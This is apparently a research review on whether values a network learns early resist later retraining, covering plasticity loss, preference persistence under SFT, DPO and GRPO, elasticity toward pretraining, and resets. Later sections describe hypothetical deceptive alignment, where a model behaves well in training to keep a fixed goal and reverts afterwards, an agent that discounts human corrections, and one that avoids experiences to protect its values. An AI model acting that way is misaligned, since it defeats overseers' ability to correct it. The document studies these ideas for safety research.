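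Under this formula, a stronger preference also takes more contrary data to remove. With β = 0.1, about 55% of the pairs would need to favor the other answer to remove a preference of 9 to 1, and about 72% to remove one of 10,000 to 1.

GRPO's result is harder to explain away, because the copy that had seen only Republican answers still leaned Republican after GRPO that rewarded only Democratic ones. This may be because GRPO teaches a model nothing when every answer in a group earns the same reward, which may also have slowed Nguyen and colleagues' model on hard mathematics problems. Here each group had eight answers, and any answer that picked the wrong option earned 0, so the model would have learned nothing from a group in which all eight were wrong.

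After one-sided SFT, the models were almost certain of their answers. Even if a model gave the other answer 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups would not include that answer. Liu and colleagues offer this to explain a different finding, that training ending with GRPO exaggerates an imbalance in the data less than the other methods do, but it would also fit the failures.

The model kept giving the Republican answer even though it earned a reward of 0 every time. This meets the definition of an entrenched value, except that it is unclear whether the preference is instrumental. But SFT easily changed the same starting model, so the cause is how GRPO uses rewards, not the network. A critic that learned absolute values would have lowered its estimate for the answer once it stopped earning reward.

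Combining DPO and GRPO often made preferences harder to remove. When DPO came first, no final mixture restored balance in 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models. When GRPO came first, the counts were 3, 7 and 0. With DPO or GRPO alone after SFT, at most two models of each kind failed. Models trained with both methods had also trained on their original mixture twice before training on the new one, so the old preference had been reinforced for longer. DPO also tends to make a model more certain of its answers, which would leave GRPO with fewer exceptions to learn from.

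When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options as a check, the trend in the scores mostly reversed too. The models had therefore learned, at least in part, to pick certain option numbers, which raises doubts about how far these preferences are opinions.

### Old preferences under new ones

Two models can reach the same score in different ways. Liu and colleagues compared such models by using five methods to try to flip their answers to the other party's. They told the model that other people or researchers gave the opposing answer, or instructed it to ignore the question and output the opposing option. They pushed its internal activations in the opposing direction. They also undid half of the last training stage's change to its weights, or trained it on 40 more examples with opposing answers to other questions. The table gives the average share of answers that flipped in Llama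 models with two stages of training.

| Preference after first stage → last stage | Endorsement | Instruction | Activations | Half of last change removed | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican → Republican | 0% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic → Democratic | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Balanced → balanced | 21% | 58% | 30% | 7% | 27% |
| Republican → Democratic | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |
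| Democratic → Republican | 2% | 6% | 23% | 48% | 35% |

Models that favored the same party after both stages were very stable, especially against prompts, while balanced models were the easiest to flip with prompts. Models that had switched sides resisted prompts about as well as those that had kept to one side, but many of their answers reverted when Liu and colleagues halved the last change to their weights. That is unsurprising, because the last change had switched them. The 40 examples are better evidence that something of the first preference survived, because they flipped more answers in the models that had switched. The gap was wider after three stages of training, when they flipped 83% and 62% of answers in the models that had switched, compared with 25% and 28% in those that had kept to one side.

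Training a new model on an old one's answers removes most of a preference, but not all. Liu and colleagues picked pairs of Llama models that leaned toward opposite groups and had each label 5,000 questions from tests of commonsense, general knowledge or arithmetic. They then trained smaller models on those labels, a process called distillation. The original pairs differed in agreement by an average of 62.8 percentage points, while the smaller models trained on their labels differed by only 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the type of model. But the difference went in the same direction for every test, type of small model and group of opinions, even though the labelled questions contained no opinions.

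### The elasticity thesis

The experiments on stances and opinions leave out pretraining, the longest stage of training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretraining leaves a model with a tendency to return to its pretrained behavior whenever it trains further, which they call elasticity. Its two parts are resistance, a tendency to keep the pretrained behavior, and rebound, a tendency to return to that behavior faster the further fine-tuning has moved the model away from it.

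Ji and colleagues base their argument on data compression. A program can use a language model's predictions to encode text, using about −log₂ p bits for a token that the model gave probability p. Better predictions make shorter codes, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. They then treat a model's whole training as compressing several datasets together. Let D₁ be the pretraining data and D₂ the much smaller alignment dataset, used to train the model toward the behavior developers want. A model of limited size does best overall by fitting D₁ well, since D₁ makes up nearly all of the total.

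They then add a small third dataset, such as later fine-tuning data, and prove that the model's fit to D₂ worsens faster than its fit to D₁ by a factor of the order of |D₁|/|D₂|. With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and 10 million tokens of alignment data, that is about 100,000. They compare this to two springs in series:

|D₁| × Δ₁ = |D₂| × Δ₂

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the model's divergence from each dataset. A larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring, so a disturbance mostly stretches the softer spring, which represents the smaller alignment dataset.

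The proof assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. A bigger worry is that the theorem describes an ideal compressor that fits all the datasets at once, while real training uses them in order and leaves the pretraining data out of later updates. A model that learned whatever came last would return to its pretrained behavior only if the new data led it there. Only experiments can show whether sequential training behaves like the ideal compressor.

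To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning. They trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. Some differences were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama2-7B on Alpaca, and others were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is weak evidence of a pull toward pretraining, because the two directions used different responses, and the lowest possible loss depends on how predictable the responses are. The later checkpoints had also passed through the earlier ones' states during fine-tuning, so backward training may only have been relearning something recent.

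The rebound test is more direct. It fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then slowed, which the paper interprets as the models approaching their pretrained behavior. The pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. But training on unsafe examples teaches unsafe answers whatever the pretraining data contain, so the decline alone does not show that pretraining causes it.

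In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless instruction examples, selected in different ways. Examples that produced large gradients moved the models closer to their pretrained versions than examples that produced medium ones. After training on the large-gradient examples, Qwen-2.5-7B had a divergence of 0.14 from its pretrained version, and attacks on its safety training succeeded 18.4% of the time. After the medium-gradient examples, the divergence was 0.18 and attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time. The large-gradient examples mostly called for much shorter answers than the model usually gave. How far a model returns toward its pretrained version therefore depends on which examples it trains on. The large gradients had only a modest tendency to point toward the pretrained weights, and only in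 the last layer.

Fine-tuned behavior does not always fade, either. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept their safety gains. The paper suggests that safety training may have left the model near a point that was also good for helpfulness, so later training required little change.

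### A pull toward pretraining or an inability to learn

A network that has lost plasticity learns poorly from new data, whichever direction the training takes. An elastic model learns quickly from data that return it toward its pretrained behavior, but has trouble retaining changes away from it. Slow change away from pretrained behavior could therefore have either cause. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to train the same model in both directions and compare the speeds.

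How well later training can correct an outdated value depends largely on when the model learned it. Elasticity should help remove a value learned in fine-tuning, but a value learned in pretraining might disappear quickly under later training and then return. Loss of plasticity would slow the correction in both cases, although Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found the loss to be mild in the larger language models they tested.

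Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained some models to answer safely and then unsafely. They trained others on bad responses that made them misbehave broadly, then on benign ones. Both groups quickly moved back toward their original behavior, and a few steps of benign training removed most of the second group's misbehavior. A general inability to learn would not produce this quick reversal. The effects of narrow training data, such as safe answers that all followed one template, wore off faster than those of varied data, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety.

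Their theory also gives a reason for strong preferences to change slowly. It assumes that the way a change to one prediction affects others stays stable during fine-tuning. Let q be the chance, at some point in a response, that the whole response will turn out to be of the desired kind. The effect of a small update on that chance is then proportional to

q(1 − q)

The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and about 0.01 when q is 0.99, so the same push has about 1/25 of the effect on a model that is nearly certain. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure the forces in their theory at the scale of a language model, and they tested the theory only for SFT with limited data.

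Huang and colleagues trained models in one direction, reversed the training until their scores matched the original baseline, and then repeated the first kind of training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned. Elasticity, the pull toward pretraining, does not explain this result alone, because it should have affected models with equal scores equally. The lasting effect of the first stage makes it easier to bring back an old behavior, including a harmful one, but it did not stop the second stage from removing the behavior.

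Differences left over from pretraining can also stay hidden until a model trains further. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models pretrained on different mixtures of data looked equally well behaved after fine-tuning, but prompts designed to draw out bad behavior still revealed differences between them.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a one-billion-parameter model trained on 49 billion tokens and trained copies of it on 500 million more tokens from different sources. They then ran the same SFT and DPO on every copy. After SFT, the copy trained on safety text refused harmful requests no more often than the copy trained on web pages. DPO on ordinary preference data then lowered the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the web copy and 24 in the safety copy. GRPO on an arithmetic task also reduced refusal much less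 in the safety copy, though both copies learned the task equally well.

The differences therefore did not come from one copy being less able to learn. They did not come from early experience either, because the safety text protected refusals only when it came last in pretraining. The same 500 million tokens had almost no effect on a copy that had already trained on about 4 trillion.

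## Does it follow that early instrumental values resist change?

Primacy bias and loss of plasticity suggest an argument that instrumental values learned early will become entrenched:

1. Early in training, an agent learns that something is a means to an end and stores a value for it.
2. Later, the means stops serving that end.
3. The agent's training data show this.
4. By then, the agent's network can no longer absorb what the data show.
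5. So the agent keeps valuing the means after the reason for valuing it has gone.

Experiments have shown something like each premise separately. The conclusion needs all four to be true of the same value in the same agent.

### Learning the means, then losing the end

Agents that use TD learning do store values for means, but they learn the values of ends first. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door example starts with a value of 0 for both, the door gives a reward of 10, and the step size is 0.1. The door's value passes 3 on the fourth visit. The key's value after n visits is 9 − 0.9^n × (9 + n), which passes 3 only on the twelfth. A network that lost plasticity very early might never learn to value a distant means. The argument works only if the network stays plastic long enough to learn the value of the means and then loses plasticity before the end disappears.

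Unlearning can also take longer than learning without any loss of plasticity. The agent's step size never changes, but the agent needs 12 visits to start preferring the key to the coin and 23 to stop, because the coin's value of 3 is closer to 0 than to 9.

It is less clear that language models store separate values for means. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent that needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, and the agent succeeded every time. When the key had no use, the agent still picked it up in 17% of trajectories. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt. That looks like an old instrumental value, but nobody had trained the agent on useless keys, so it had no evidence against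 the habit.

The second premise also needs care, because the argument works only if the means stops earning the reward that the agent actually receives. A means often serves several ends. If the key opens five equally good doors, one empty door should lower the key's value only a little. A means may also keep earning reward after it has stopped being useful to people. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent trained on a learned reward function in the game Private Eye. It walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, mostly without jumping up to catch him, because the learned function kept rewarding it for being there.

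### Why an outdated value can persist

The main problem is the step from the third premise to the fourth. An agent can keep an outdated value for at least five reasons, and loss of plasticity is only one of them.

| Why the value persists | An example | What should correct it |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | A rat presses a lever during a test in which no pellets come | Experience of the changed outcome |
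| Evidence that does not spread | An agent learns the new reward at one end point but not what it means for the routes there | Data or planning that connects the means to the end |
| Stale data | Old rewards in DreamerV2's replay buffer keep its estimate too high | Removing the outdated records |
| Too weak a signal | GRPO gives every wrong answer in a group the same score | A method that learns from uniform failure, or larger updates |
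| A network that cannot fit the evidence | Rainbow's weights barely change on its tenth visit to a game | Restoring the network's ability to learn |

These explanations predict different results in the following experiment. Suppose a researcher trains a new network to reproduce all the old network's value estimates, including the 9 for the key, and then trains both on the same further data. If the data or the training method is at fault, both networks should keep the outdated value for about the same time. If the old network has lost plasticity, the new one should correct the value sooner, and the old one should also have trouble learning something unrelated.

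The old and new language models must be trained on the same data. If each generated its own answers under GRPO, the new model might happen to try an alternative that the old one never tried, and the resulting difference would look like loss of plasticity.

A network can also fail to generalize from evidence because of how it fits that evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a model with high capacity and little corrective feedback can fit the feedback as a special case without changing its broader policy. Such an agent might learn that one door is empty and still collect keys for all the others. A new network of the same size might do the same, so this need not be a loss of plasticity either.

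The buffer test, in which a fresh agent learned well from a failed agent's data, is a good reason to take the last explanation seriously. But most of the persistence in the LoCA experiments and in the language models' preferences fits the other four explanations better.

### Old goals in networks that can still learn

Brown and Young (2026) came close to testing the argument in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. They trained 12 agents for 3 million steps on one goal each, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on one of eight goals, producing 96 agents with two stages of training. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded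 which one it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

The agents' old goals persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favored blue objects and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on red crosses. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern. Yet they could still learn, since their reward often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered.

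Brown and Young call the persistence "consistent with" plasticity effects, but their own model of it does not need any loss of plasticity. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training with a single object in the maze changes the underlying weights only in the direction of that object's features. If w₀ is the list of weights before a stage of training, the list after it is

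w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here φ marks which features the goal has, S describes how readily the network learns each feature and confuses it with others, and 1/τ is the value that the goal reaches by the end of the stage. In the simplest case, the network learns all features equally well and never confuses them. If 1/τ is 2 and all values start at 0, the formula gives these results:

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
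|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because the second stage has no blue objects or diamonds to learn about. In the third, red already supplies half the value of a red cross, so the cross shape gains only half as much as it would in a new agent. Brown and Young saw this in their real agents too. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued the cross shape much less than one that trained only on red crosses.

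An early value can therefore survive, and even hold back a new one, in a learner whose ability to learn never changes. It survives because the new data don't contradict it, which puts these experiments among the cases in which no contrary evidence arrives. The goals also earned reward directly, so they were ends rather than means.

The agent would get evidence against the old goal from mazes that contained the old object without a reward. Brown and Young derive the update for mazes with a second, unrewarded object. One term in this update lowers the unrewarded object's value, and its strength depends on the product of the agent's probabilities of choosing each object. The term is therefore weak if the agent almost never goes for the unrewarded object, and also if it almost always does, because then it hardly ever reaches the rewarded one. A strong preference for the old object can therefore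 slow its own correction even when the network has no fault.

Brown and Young also tested how much the order of training matters. They fitted several models to the agents' choices and compared their prediction errors. The full model's error was 0.151, and a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, at 0.153. A version that used only the last goal had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. Which goals an agent had trained on therefore mattered much more than their order. Order had a clear effect mainly when the two goals shared a feature. They trained each agent only once, with one type of network, so small differences between agents may be chance.

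### A slowdown that affects every lesson

The fourth premise is that the network can no longer absorb the evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) gives some direct support from an experiment on value estimates. It trained an agent for 200 million frames, saved its policy every 10 million frames, and estimated the true value of the states that each policy visited. A network then had to learn these sets of values one after another. It took longer and longer to reduce its error on each new set unless it started with fresh weights. A critic faces a similar task when a reward changes, although in this experiment every value in the set changed, not just one.

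But loss of plasticity slows all learning, not just the correction of outdated values. In the key-and-door example, a step size ten times smaller makes the agent about ten times slower both to learn to prefer the key and to stop preferring it. Slower learning does favor whatever the network learned first, so whether it is harmful depends on what the network has learned by the time it slows down. It would also protect good early values from bad later training. For example, an agent that had learned to ask permission before acting would be slower to drop the habit if someone started rewarding it for acting without asking.

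Inertia is not entirely neutral, though, because instrumental values depend on facts about the world that can change. A value that was right when the agent learned it can later become wrong, so the longer a network goes without updating, the more of its instrumental values are likely to be out of date.

A network that learns poorly may still lose its old values. Updates for other tasks can overwrite them by accident, as happened to Rainbow. Such a network might lose the value of the key without learning that the door is empty. It therefore doesn't follow from the premises that early instrumental values resist change, unless the network also retains what it learned.

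Early learning can prevent an agent from learning one later task but not others. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm on a series of tasks for 3 million steps each. Agents that started from scratch learned to push an object past a wall almost perfectly. Agents that had first learned to sweep an object into a hole failed completely at pushing, whether they used SAC or PPO, but then did much better on a third task, closing a window.

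A general loss of plasticity doesn't easily explain why learning failed on the second task but succeeded on the third. The usual indicators of plasticity loss were also mixed. Many units had become nearly inactive and the features had lost variety, but the weights were still changing a lot and the error function still curved in many directions. Four remedies for plasticity loss did not fix the failure. Across 780 runs with pairs of tasks, the harm to the second task depended on the tasks, their order and the algorithm. With SAC, for example, pushing tasks did little harm to the task that followed but were learned less well when they came second.

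This is closer to what the argument needs, because something about the first lesson interfered with a specific later one. But the cause may be poor exploration rather than a failure to fit the evidence. These agents collect their own data, and an arm that keeps making sweeping movements may rarely discover how to push an object past a wall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* warns that a failure to explore can be mistaken for a loss of plasticity.

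Wang, Dorchen and Jin describe a more selective way for an agent to become hard to correct. An agent that can modify its own learning process might learn from both task rewards and human corrections, then gradually give corrections less weight because they interfere with the task. It would keep improving at the task while corrections had less and less effect. They regard loss of plasticity in ordinary networks as a related safety problem, since a system can stay competent while becoming harder to correct. But dead units and growing weights do not selectively weaken learning from corrections. The argument would be much stronger for agents that can rewrite their own update rules, but Wang, Dorchen and Jin say they have not yet validated their account on deployed systems.

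### Large networks and the order of data

The order of training data usually seems to matter only a little in language models, though it should matter a great deal if early training left deep marks on a network. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, in random order or in one of three orders based on linguistic features, and added some runs with 1 billion parameters. Data order affected training stability most in the smaller models, which fits Harwani and Zheng's finding that spare capacity reduces the harm of a bad start.

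*What Should Data Teach?* (2026) tests the effect of order alone by giving a model the same opening data in three orders. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, differed by only 0.4% between the best order and the worst. Starting a model on a planned curriculum also had a lasting but very small effect. After 75 billion tokens, the curriculum model's perplexity was still 0.4% lower than an ordinary model's, and it was ahead on every type of text.

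*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from data order. It took three curricula that had worked well early and then got worse, and kept only the data each model had seen up to its best point. New models trained on those data in shuffled order did better than models given ordinary random training, but the models trained in the original order did better still. The comparison somewhat favors the ordered models, because it measures them at their best point.

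In theory, large networks should depend less on the order of their training data. Each update changes a very large network only slightly, so the network behaves more like a linear model, and order makes less difference to where a linear model ends up. But developers also train larger models on more data, so the total change may not shrink. And a nearly linear model tends to stay close to where it started, so it keeps old behavior that the new data don't contradict.

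None of these studies measured values, and an average over billions of words could hide a large change in how a model treats one subject. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro did find that order affected behavior. Safety text protected a model's refusals only when it came last in pretraining, a recency effect that is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

### Path dependence and "crystallized" goals

Alignment researchers discuss this question as path dependence. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes high from low path dependence. If it is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each one learns along the way. If it is low, training finds much the same simple solution whatever happens early on.

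Hubinger gives evidence both that similar training runs can end in very different models (high path dependence) and that they tend to end in similar ones (low path dependence). The evidence for high path dependence is that copies of the language model BERT trained on the same data sometimes generalized very differently, and that reinforcement learning agents with identical setups can succeed in one run and fail in another. The evidence for low path dependence is that some small networks first memorize arithmetic problems and then, after long training, settle on the exact algorithm. Hubinger also cites work in which gradient descent found particular solutions about as often as randomly sampling weights and keeping only those that performed well. He leans "a little bit towards low path dependence" but considers both very much possible.

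The evidence for high path dependence gives only limited support to the claim that early values last, because chance events late in training can also make two runs differ. Results from the arithmetic networks do not show that a network will always replace its first solution. In the version that Lyle and colleagues studied, networks kept their memorized answers until the researchers raised the learning rate.

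Hubinger also describes how a goal could become fixed for a reason unrelated to plasticity. A model first learns a rough proxy for what its trainers want, such as collecting gold coins. It then learns that it is in training, and gradient descent turns the proxy into a long-term goal. Doing whatever training rewards now helps the model keep that goal and pursue it later. A model with the goal of collecting stamps would behave the same way and earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favor one goal over another, and the model's proxies "have essentially crystallized". Hubinger makes an exception for regularization, such as weight decay, which changes weights regardless of reward.

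A model that secretly wanted keys could be perfectly plastic, and it would behave differently from one that had lost plasticity. Once opening the door stopped earning reward, a network that couldn't learn would keep fetching the key during training. The deceptive model would stop right away, then start again when it believed that training was over. It would also do well on any test of its ability to learn, so its trainers might conclude that it had revalued the key when it had only changed its behavior. This kind of deception requires a model that understands its own training and plans around it, which the argument from plasticity does not.

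Others object that a goal can be lost even if training doesn't directly select against it. As training improves the rest of the network, it may find a more capable arrangement that doesn't use the parts where the old goal was stored. On this view, gradient descent reaches roughly the same capabilities whatever path it takes, and the agent's final goal is close to arbitrary. An early value would then not be entrenched, but training wouldn't properly correct it either.

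Reinforcement learning also has a source of path dependence that doesn't involve the network, because what an agent values affects which data it collects. Even the agent that stores its values in a simple table never finishes correcting the key's value once it has switched to the coin.

### Updating values too much or too little

It would not always be good for an agent to revalue everything quickly. No reward function captures exactly what people want. If an agent keeps adjusting its values to match the reward more closely, it will eventually match the reward's mistakes as well. An agent rewarded for human approval may learn to value anything that produces approval, including deception.

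An obvious solution is to stop updating the agent's values at some point, but its values then depend on when the updates stopped and what it had learned by then. A deeper problem is that the meaning of a value can shift even when nobody changes the value. An agent that values "being helpful" will learn new facts and meet situations its training never covered, and it may apply the idea in ways its designers would reject.

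An agent might also protect its values by avoiding experiences that would change them, much as people avoid addictive drugs. If it could predict that opening the door would make it stop caring about keys, it might leave the door closed. This would be another case of missing evidence, but one the agent caused on purpose.

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, give three reasons it can be useful for people to stick to a goal. It saves the effort of reconsidering every option, protects long-term plans from passing temptations, and keeps people motivated when the real benefits are distant or abstract. The paper illustrates the third with an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People may take up a sport for exercise or company, but once a game starts they want to win. The goal then becomes motivating in itself and can outlast the reasons for adopting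 it.

People can become attached to a goal quickly. In one study that Holton and colleagues review, participants chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to stick with their choice after seeing the costs, even though they had not yet invested anything in it.

In another study, people who were making progress toward a goal increasingly ignored improvements in the alternatives, but still responded when their own goal lost value. Holton and colleagues suggest that people may compare a goal's current worth with a stored standard, such as a long-run average, instead of constantly reassessing every alternative. An agent that worked this way might miss a coin that had become more valuable, but it would notice an empty door. Loss of plasticity would slow its response to both, so human persistence is a poor model for a network that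 has become worse at learning.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No published study appears to have tested the whole argument. A direct test would build a useful means into an environment, train agents for different lengths of time and then remove the reward that made the means useful. Some agents would have to train past the point where plasticity starts to decline, which for the simulated ant on constant friction would be well over 3 million steps.

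After the change, the researchers would record a fixed set of visits to the key and the empty door, leave out the old rewards, and train three networks on it:

- the original network;
- a new network with random weights;
- a new network that has first learned to copy the original's value estimates.

Training both networks on the same recorded visits would rule out differences in exploration. The random network would show whether the right values can be learned from the data. The copy would be needed to measure how quickly a network unlearns an old value.

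The researchers would count how many updates each network needed before it valued the key below the coin. They would also train a temporary copy of the original network, with its weights intact, on an unrelated task to see whether it still learned as well as a new network.

| Original network corrects the key's value | Fresh copy corrects it | Original network learns the unrelated task | Likely explanation |
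|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly | Quickly | Well | No entrenchment |
| Slowly | Slowly | Well | The data or the training method |
| Slowly | Quickly | Badly | Loss of plasticity |
| Slowly | Quickly | Well | Something specific to what the network learned about the key |

The last result would be the most worrying for anyone concerned about early values. It would also resemble the failures Ahn and colleagues found, which depended on the earlier task and did not match the usual signs of plasticity loss.

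Earlier studies provide parts of this design. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared a network that kept training as its environment changed with one whose weights the experimenters reset before each round. The continuing network did worse under two kinds of change. Under a third, it benefited somewhat from its earlier training but generalized less well. *AltNet* (2025) notes that loss of plasticity is hard to detect directly because researchers have not identified its cause.

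It would also help to add a new useful means at the same time as the old one loses its use. If the network is equally slow to learn about both, allowing for how far each value has to move, it has a general problem with learning. If it is much slower to lower the old value, something specific to that value is slowing the change. Checking the actor separately would help too, because an agent may keep fetching a key after its critic has stopped assigning value to it.

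Researchers could run a similar test on a language model. They could reward it for correct answers and give it a reference tool that supplies them, so that it learns to consult the tool as a means to answering correctly. Then they could make the tool's answers useless and see how long the model keeps consulting it. They would have to make sure it sometimes answered without the tool, so that GRPO had some successes to reinforce.

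## Resetting parts of a network

If a new network can learn from data that an old one fails on, one remedy is to replace the old one partway through training. Nikishin and colleagues turned their buffer test into a training method that does this repeatedly. It works with any agent that has a replay buffer:

1. Train the agent as usual for a fixed number of steps.
2. Give the last few layers of its networks new random weights, and clear the optimizer's running averages for them.
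3. Keep the replay buffer and return at once to ordinary training.
4. Repeat, usually 3 to 10 times per run.

They adapted the method to SAC, DrQ and an Atari-playing agent called SPR.

| Agent | Layers reset | Interval | Buffer keeps | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 | 20,000 steps | Everything | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All | 200,000 steps | Everything | 501 | 656 |
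| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 steps | Latest 100,000 transitions | 569 | 762 |

The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Each score is the best that Nikishin and colleagues found across several training settings.

Resets did not help on every task. SAC already did well on cheetah-run, and resets did not improve it. With resets, SPR's average score fell from 2.1 to −9.0 in Pong but rose from about 8,900 to 60,200 in Up N Down.

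Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step. The table gives SAC's scores at different replay ratios with the other settings fixed.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets seem to have hurt performance, though the margins of error overlap. One likely reason is that the new networks get only 200,000 updates before the next reset, compared with 6.4 million at 32 updates per step. So resets are mainly a way to make intensive training on old data safe, and an agent that trains lightly may gain little from them.

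### Why the agent recovers quickly

An agent performs badly just after its networks are reset, but on cheetah-run it returned to its earlier level within a few thousand steps. Nikishin and colleagues explain this by treating the replay buffer as a model of the world. The agent forgets how to behave but keeps its records of what happens when it acts, and it can relearn from them. When the researchers also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

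They also ruled out some other explanations. DrQ did about as well when they reset the layers to their original random weights as when they drew new ones, so the original weights were not the problem. Clearing only the optimizer's averages made no difference. Penalizing large weights didn't rescue the heavily primed SAC agent at any of the eleven strengths they tried. The problem was therefore what training had done to the weights, and ordinary regularization was not enough to undo it.

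### Resets in noisy environments

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether resets also help when an agent's observations or actions are noisy. Random errors should average out over many samples unless the agent gives too much weight to the early ones. They trained SAC on three simulated movement tasks with resets, layer normalization, both or neither.

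Resets helped on the two harder tasks, quadruped-run and humanoid-walk, but not on walker-run. Their advantage, averaged over the tasks, grew as the observations became noisier. Resets alone beat resets combined with layer normalization at all three levels of observation noise, but the combination did better when the actions were noisy. These rankings come from three tasks with five runs per setting, so small differences may not hold elsewhere.

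They tested plasticity by adding a random offset between −1 and 1 to each of the critic's own predictions and measuring how much of the resulting error it could remove. This is closer to revaluation than fitting random functions is, because the critic had to change values it already held. On quadruped-run, most agents that did no better than random had critics that failed this test badly. On walker-run, noise left the critics more plastic on average.

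The worst failure had a different cause. With the noisiest observations on quadruped-run, the ordinary SAC agent's value estimates grew out of control, and the agent never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that in noisy environments, keeping TD learning stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early samples. A reset fixes runaway estimates by discarding them, but this does not show that it would also correct a modest, outdated estimate that the agent's data still support.

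### Old rewards in the buffer

Suppose the door's reward drops from 10 to 0 halfway through a run of a million steps. Nikishin and colleagues' SAC agents keep every transition, so if the agent opens the door at a steady rate, half the stored openings will still have a reward of 10 at the end of the run. A new critic that fitted this buffer perfectly would value the door at 5 and the key at 4.5, which is still more than the coin's 3. The agent would therefore learn to fetch the key again after every reset.

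A reset would help only if the old critic's values did not yet match its data, for example if it still valued the key at 9 when the data in the buffer supported 4.5. DrQ's shorter buffer would do more to correct the value, since it would drop the old rewards after 100,000 steps.

Old values can also survive in the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that SAC and DrQ use to compute training targets. If the programmer reset only the critic, the target network would still assign the door a value of 10, and the new critic would at first learn a value of 9 for the key. Nikishin and colleagues therefore reset the target network too.

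With DrQ, resetting only the critic brought most of the benefit, but resetting the actor, critic and target network together was the most reliable choice.

### Corrected rewards

If someone deletes or corrects the old records, a new critic has nothing to unlearn. Its estimate for the key starts near 0, which happens to be right, and every door opening in the buffer confirms it. Its estimate for the coin also starts near 0, but it can learn the coin's value from the records still in the buffer.

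The programmer must then decide which records to correct. The buffer with local forgetting is one solution. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) proposes a statistical method for environments in which a few rewards or transitions change between deployments. The method uses confidence sets (ranges of values consistent with the data) to choose how much history to use for each reward and each set of transitions. An agent could ignore the door's old rewards while still using all its records of the coin and the maze.

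*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that an agent must update after a change to succeed, but it is unclear which of its old weights or data are worth keeping. A full reset with an intact buffer discards all the weights and keeps all the data, which is the opposite of what is needed if the network can still learn and the data are out of date. In the arm task, DreamerV2 learned the new reward without a network reset once its buffer stopped supplying data with the old reward.

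### Old features under a new last layer

Resetting only the last layer, as with SPR, erases the key's learned value but leaves the features it was based on. Suppose red doors lose their reward, blue doors keep theirs, and the agent opens both equally often. If the critic's earlier layers ignore colour, a new last layer can do no better than value every door at 5. The agent then values every key at 4.5 and still prefers a useless red key to the coin.

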